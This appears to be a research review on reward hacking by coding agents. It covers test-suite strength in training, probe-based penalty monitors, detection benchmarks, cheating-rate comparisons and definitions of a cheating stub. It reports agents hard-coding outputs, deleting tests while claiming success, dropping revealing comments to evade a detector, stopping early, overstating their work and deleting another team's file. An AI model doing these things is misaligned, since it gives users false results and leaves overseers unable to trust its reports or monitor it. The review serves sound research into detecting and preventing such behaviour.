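*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Zhang, compares training with weaker and stronger tests. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In five runs, the model earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task. In five others, it had to pass a different set of about 105 tests per task, generated by the EvalPlus project. All the runs used the same tasks and settings and lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the method and the size of difference that would matter before seeing the results.

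Zhang then gave both groups 292 new tasks and scored them all with the EvalPlus tests. The models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half of Zhang's 1.5-point threshold. But the models had improved by less than three points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a sizeable part of that gain.

The original tests rewarded some wrong code during training. About 15% of the programs that earned reward failed the EvalPlus tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. So roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were confirmed to be wrong.

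Wrong programs that passed the weak tests earned about the same share of the reward at the end of training as at the start. When correct and wrong programs passed in the same group, they earned the same reward, so training favoured neither. But on the weakest tasks, where every passing program sampled before training had failed the EvalPlus tests, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a correct program. Across all tasks, in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the EvalPlus tests, so training encouraged only those programs. Even so, the model did not converge on a single trick. In the largest recurring set of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found none.

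Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which only suspect programs passed did not grow. For one model, though, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

The average could hide damage on particular tasks. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, the first model did 1.6 points better after training on the stronger tests. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and one of the other models did 1.4 points worse.

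This is the most direct evidence available on partial or mistaken code. It shows that stronger tests made the training score more accurate but did little to improve what these small models learned in a short run. It is much weaker evidence about stubs, because the models don't seem to have written any. The mutant-based reward that Mohsin and colleagues used did help in a harder setting.

### A penalty for code that looks like a shortcut

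Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, left the weak tests in place and added a penalty. The penalty depends on a monitor, a small classifier that reads the internal states Qwen3-8B computes while writing code. They trained the monitor on 133,009 attempts, most of which GPT-5.4 had judged for signs of a shortcut, such as hard-coded outputs or code that handles only the tested inputs. The reward is

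R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they don't, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model worked on competition programming problems and could read the tests but not change them. Its instructions were to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and they stated that a program could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues call this shortcut cheating, although the instructions permitted it.

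They trained the model for 120 steps and regularly tested it on 60 other problems. These results come from training on a mixture of sound tests and tests with a deliberately wrong expected value:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
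| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

When all the tests were sound, a penalty strength of 10 reduced the cheating share to 4.7% with one version of the monitor and 1.5% with another. Jiang and colleagues give two different figures, 85.1% and 93.4%, for the same training without a penalty.

The weakest penalty failed even though the monitor recognised the shortcuts. Its average score was 0.88 for cheating solutions that passed and 0.16 for attempts that failed. With λ = 0.5, the average rewards were

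cheating pass: 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56

failed attempt: 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08.

Cheating still received a much higher reward than failing. With the same scores and λ = 10, a cheating pass would receive −7.8 and a failed attempt −1.6, so training would discourage cheating.

Strong penalties also led to more correct code. The share of attempts that the judge considered honest and that passed a held-out test suite rose from 3–6% to 16–17%. But another 9–12% of attempts were honest solutions that passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones. The penalty targeted deliberate shortcuts, so the model could still earn full reward for an incomplete program that happened to pass the visible tests.

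### Runs that ended in empty files

Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs to step 360, using only sound tests. The pairs compare two penalties, both at strength 10, so they don't show what would have happened without a penalty. The rival penalty used a self-report probe, which reads the model's internal states at the end of a prompt containing its finished code, a question about whether it responded truthfully, and the supplied answer "Yes".

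| Training step | Honest passes, HACKTRACE | Honest passes, self-report | Empty solutions, HACKTRACE | Empty solutions, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3% | 18.5% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 7.2% | 17% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 2.2% | 21% | 90% |

By step 360, the judge found no cheating in any of the 20 runs. But in nine of the ten self-report runs, the model was submitting an empty file at least 88% of the time, and in seven it solved nothing. One HACKTRACE run had collapsed in the same way. Another had produced only empty files at step 120 but passed 20% of the problems at step 360. Without a penalty, the model submitted no empty files at step 120.

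The collapse probably happened because the self-report probe penalised honest code too heavily. Late in the first 120 steps, an honest passing solution lost an average of 1.99 points, more than the 1 point it earned for passing. Under HACKTRACE, it lost an average of 0.05 points. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the self-report probe on more complete labels, the collapse disappeared, and its runs kept about as many honest passes as those with the best HACKTRACE monitor. An empty file is a stub, but it lowers the measured cheating rate because it never passes, so that rate means little without the number of problems solved.

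A model can also learn to evade the monitor. When the penalty came from a detector that looked only at the words in the code, the model stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. By step 240, the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The HACKTRACE monitor, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Before training, the word-based detector had been good at separating honest code from shortcuts, so good detection at that stage doesn't guarantee that a detector will provide a useful reward.

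### Why the results differ

The experiments started with very different rates of shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the permission to hard-code answers, the untrained model took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, compared with 22% when the instructions allowed them. In the earlier formula, the pull of a given difference in reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that take the shortcut:

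with permission: 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172

without permission: 0.009 × 0.991 ≈ 0.009.

The same reward therefore pushes the model toward the shortcut about 19 times as strongly at the start of training when the instructions allow it. Permission made much less difference when the model could edit the tests. In that setting, shortcuts appeared in 19.5% of attempts without the phrase "by any means necessary" and 16.3% with it.

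Task difficulty has a similar effect. In Zhang's runs with the stronger tests, about half of the training attempts passed, so a shortcut offered little advantage. On the competition problems, roughly two-thirds of attempts failed the visible tests even under a strong penalty. Difficulty may also explain why adding tests to *SpecBench* narrowed the gap on the database task but widened it on the compiler task, although that experiment involved no training.

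The length of training can also change the result. With a penalty strength of 1, the HACKTRACE runs had a cheating share of 29.8% over the first 120 steps, but the six that continued had none between steps 260 and 360. Zhang saw no comparable change when training lasted twice as long. The models also differed in size, with about one billion parameters in Zhang's experiments and eight billion or more in the others.

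Because all of this varied at once, the results can't be attributed to any single factor. But they fit the simple calculation, in which a stronger check matters most when the model already takes shortcuts often and honest attempts usually fail.

### How well do reviewers recognise wrong code?

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld built *EvilGenie* from 154 hard programming problems. They gave agents most of the tests and held back up to ten per problem. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the set used to compare judges had only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged.

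Held-out tests added little to the judge, missing some partial solutions and rejecting some honest ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote six partial solutions that passed all the visible tests, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. Two of its honest solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to code that passed them would have missed these programs.

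*EvilGenie* calls the partial solutions "heuristic". One kind solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld class such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. The distinction greatly affects the figures, since 20.7% of Claude's solutions were heuristic and only 2.1% had hard-coded tests. Both numbers are needed to judge how often agents write trivial implementations.

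Reviewers did much worse on TRACE, a benchmark released in January with the paper *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). It contains 517 records of coding sessions, about half of them honest, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The sessions cover 54 kinds of reward hack, including code aimed at particular tests and implementations with hard-coded values.

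GPT-5.2 had the best detection score, with 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Having more honest sessions to compare with also helped. The score averages how well a model identifies hacks and how well it identifies honest work, counting both missed cases and false alarms, so it is not the share of hacks caught. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on an evenly split set.

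Models had more trouble with hacks that require understanding the task than with those visible in the form of the code. Stubs are therefore probably hard to detect, because `return xs` looks like ordinary code until the reviewer considers what the function should do. But Deshpande and colleagues asked for subtle hacks and tested models that have since been replaced, so the 63% result doesn't establish a limit for current models.

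Zhang ran a more recent test using the wrong programs from the MBPP experiment. Judges read passing programs without running them, and Zhang measured how often a judge rated a wrong program as more suspicious than a correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 on programs by two of the small models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 0.89.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 when judging its own wrong programs. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 on a small model's programs but 0.64 on its own. The two models scored just as low on each other's code, so the programs themselves were probably harder to judge. If this holds more widely, a reviewer that works early in training may become less useful as the model improves and its remaining mistakes become less obvious. Zhang describes the comparison as exploratory, and it covers only two models on short exercises.

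### How often do current models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and the company has tested 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same tests:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
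|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may not be meaningful. According to Faisal, each variant ran five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan's rates measure reward hacking in general, which includes tampering with a scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using. A model could avoid all such behaviour and still submit an incomplete program that passes weak tests. Gray Swan also tests finished models, so its results can't show whether stronger tests, penalties or something else in training produced the low rates.

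## When is such code a cheat, and when is it unfinished or honest work?

The same stub can be a normal step in writing a program or part of a false claim to have finished it. Researchers disagree about when to call it reward hacking if incorrect code passes its tests, and their definitions mostly leave out whether the agent told the user that the work was incomplete. Whether it did is one of the easier things to check, because anyone with the agent's logs can compare its report with what it did. It is much harder to find out what the agent intended and what it was capable of.

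### A constant on purpose

Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, calls its temporary hard-coding step "fake it". In one example from *Green Bar Patterns*, a chapter of his book *Test Driven Development: By Example*, a testing tool's summary line starts as the fixed text "1 run, 0 failed". The programmer then replaces the 1 with a count of the tests.

The next test can force a programmer to replace a constant with more general code. Lecture slides from George Mason University use the template "Hello, ${name}", which should produce a greeting with a given name. A method that always returns "Hello, Reader" passes the first test, which uses the name "Reader". A second test with a different name fails until the method returns "Hello, " followed by the given name. The revised method still ignores the template's text, so it would also produce "Hello" for "Goodbye, ${name}", and a third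 test would be needed to catch that error.

Some practitioners call this step cheating without meaning it as a criticism. QWAN's *TDD Heuristics* (2021), a guide for programmers, describes the fake as correct behaviour for a very limited scope.

A programmer who builds the list function this way might begin with `return []`, which passes the test for the empty list. To pass the test for `[3]`, the programmer might then change it to `return xs`, which also passes the test for `[1, 2]` and is identical to the stub in the earlier examples. The next test would expect `[2, 1]` to become `[1, 2]`, and the programmer would have to replace the stub to pass it. If the programmer instead delivered the function as finished before adding that test, the same line would mislead the user.

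Beck's defence of "fake it" applies to a constant used temporarily to help write the real code. In *Genie Wants to Leap*, he describes AI tools that get stuck in large code reorganisations and delete tests or write fake implementations in order to "succeed". These tools use the fake instead of writing the real code.

### Four positions on the name

Zhao and colleagues count any gap between results on visible and held-out tests as reward hacking, whatever caused it. They therefore apply the term to both a table of stored answers and the disconnected database handlers, which they do not consider deliberate.

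Ma and colleagues deny that their agents cheated, because the tests were honest. That means the tests didn't require the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that the agents behaved properly. The three list tests are honest in the same sense, since a correct function passes them all, but `return xs` passes them too. Ma and colleagues concede that if the agents knew a demo app is supposed to use the library, then copying the code into the demo was an integrity failure, "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy".

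*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary false positives by how the agent passed the tests. In an ordinary false positive, incomplete tests accept a wrong solution. In reward hacking, the agent passes through an illegitimate process, such as looking up the original fix or editing the tests. By this standard, an agent that copies a correct fix from the internet is reward hacking, but one that arrives at a stub through ordinary debugging isn't.

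The Qwen Team's list of suspicious behaviour blurs the line between cheating and unfinished or honest work, because it includes "visible-test overfitting". Their automated review found this in 30% of one model's training attempts. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so overfitting was not associated with success. Harder tasks may explain some of the difference, since they could both lower the pass rate and make overfitting more likely.

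The distinction also affects what the team's monitor can correct. The monitor penalises suspicious ways of getting information, such as searching for the original pull request. It raised the average share of "clean" passes on three benchmarks from 40.2% to 60.5%. But a pass counts as clean if it doesn't trigger the monitor, so a stub could qualify if the agent hadn't looked anything up.

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a failure that seems to fall outside reward hacking. During training, agents reasoned about which tests the grader would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and stopped as soon as those passed. They did not alter assertions, hard-code expected values or tamper with the reward. Fu concludes that they exploited no loophole and were doing just enough to satisfy the grader they imagined.

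Fu presents one example as early stopping, but it arguably fits the other category too. An agent writes a test that expects an empty list to produce an empty list, then writes `return []`, so the function contains only the expected value. A programmer using "fake it" might begin the same way.

### The same three cases under each position

Suppose three agents work on the list function. Each agent's code passes the three visible tests but fails a held-out test in which `[8, 1, 8]` should become `[1, 8]`.

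The first agent submits `return xs` with a comment, `# TODO: sort and remove duplicates`, and tells the user that these steps are missing. The second, a weak model, submits its best attempt, `list(set(xs))`, on the mistaken assumption that converting a set to a list sorts it. The third could have written the function but submits `return xs` without a comment and reports that the function is complete.

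| Position | Labelled TODO | Best the model could do | Stub reported as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: any gap is hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |
| Ma and colleagues: honest tests mean no cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| *The Verification Horizon*: the process decides | Hacking only if the agent fitted the code to the tests | Ordinary false positive | Hacking only if the agent fitted the code to the tests |
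| Fu: stopping early is a separate failure | Early stopping, if the agent could have finished | Neither | Early stopping, or hacking if it hard-coded an answer |

None of these positions uses what the agent told the user to separate the first case from the third. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives all three a gap of 100 percentage points. The process rule and Fu's distinction can both excuse the weak model, but neither gives the first agent credit for its comment.

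A reward based only on the visible tests also doesn't depend on the comment, so training encourages all three submissions equally. Whether a submission is called a cheat, unfinished or honest work matters little to a developer fixing the reward, since the tests need to cover more in every case, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

### Intent and ability

Calling such code a cheat usually implies that the agent knew it was not doing what the user wanted. The best evidence of that knowledge is a record of the agent's reasoning. In one real session, an agent noted privately that it had removed a failing test, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅". Without the note, the message could have been read as an honest mistake.

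Such notes are not always available, and their absence proves little. Fu cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, often without mentioning this in its written reasoning. False reports are also ambiguous, since an agent that describes a missing library as complete may not have noticed the gap or may be trying to hide it.

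Giving the same model another chance under different conditions can show whether it was able to do more. Fu reports that forcing agents to keep working improves the results a lot, which suggests that many of them could have done more the first time. If the second attempt succeeds, the model had the ability, at least when forced to continue, but a second failure doesn't show that it lacked the ability, since it may have stopped early again.

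The extra attempt also has to test the right skill. Ma and colleagues point out that one agent ran the supplied tests 114 times, and conclude that it was capable of checking its work but not disposed to do so. But running someone else's tests is easier than working out how a user would try the library, so the agent's persistence is weak evidence that it could have designed a suitable check by itself.

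### Disclosure and harm

Judging disclosure takes less guesswork because a reviewer can compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and report how much they had covered. The files fitted within each model's working memory, so their total length did not excuse leaving any unopened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

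Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. These rates come from file reviews and don't apply directly to stubs, but an agent's claim to have implemented sorting could likewise be compared with the code it wrote.

An agent may disclose a shortcut only when asked. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Claude models admitted all 55 of their test-fitted solutions when asked for a final report. Before that, two of the models had mentioned none of their 52 such solutions.

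A disclosure must also identify what is actually missing or untested. Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, "let me know if you hit issues" doesn't count as a warning that the agent never ran the tests. The rubric also excuses an agent that lacked the knowledge to report accurately. This would include the weak model that believed sets were sorted, unless it also claimed to have tested that belief when it hadn't.

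Mocks create a similar problem when an agent claims more than a legitimate test showed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a plugin that hung when its host program started. The agent's fix passed a test that used a mock in place of the host's real services. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent should have reported that the plugin worked with the mock but had not been tried with the real program.

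Showing harm requires evidence about what happened after the user received the work. Yang and colleagues followed cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. These figures leave out false claims that nobody noticed, which may do the most harm.

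You can't tell a cheat from an honest failure by the harm alone. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but the admission gave the user a reason to keep looking.

The best place to start with the three list functions is therefore what each agent disclosed. The first agent's work is unfinished and honestly described. The second agent made an honest mistake, and the remedy is a better test or a stronger model. The third agent's report is misleading even if nobody can prove why it wrote the stub, but calling that agent a cheat requires further evidence that it knew the function was incomplete. The harm a bug causes helps decide which problem to fix first, but even serious harm isn't evidence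 of dishonesty.

### How often agents overstate their work

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang of the research organisation Transluce studied about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged whether an agent had given the user a better picture of the work than the record supported. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe finding and could overturn it.

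| Sessions | Number judged | Severe overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 0.1% |

The SWE-chat rate corresponds to about 86 sessions. The study counted a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into production. Genuine mistakes did not count as flagrant. Comparisons between models are unreliable because developers used different models for different tasks.

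Yang and colleagues also sampled SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.2%). Most of the difference probably arises because they counted any claim that went beyond the agent's records, however minor, and did not require evidence that the agent knew better. One claim in their wider collection was a wrong count of to-do items, 14 instead of 10.

Neither study examines stubs separately. Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. Many of these involved real but partial changes. One agent added a dropdown menu to one component and reported that all its changes were in place, but the page the user cared about still had plain text boxes.

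Transluce's rate could be higher or lower than the rate of misleading stubs, because it includes false claims about approvals and deployments and leaves out stubs that the agent disclosed or whose effects were minor. Selena Zhang's team also chose not to measure laziness. They saw agents that seemed to avoid attempting a task, but found it hard to prove from a transcript that an agent had neglected something it could have done.
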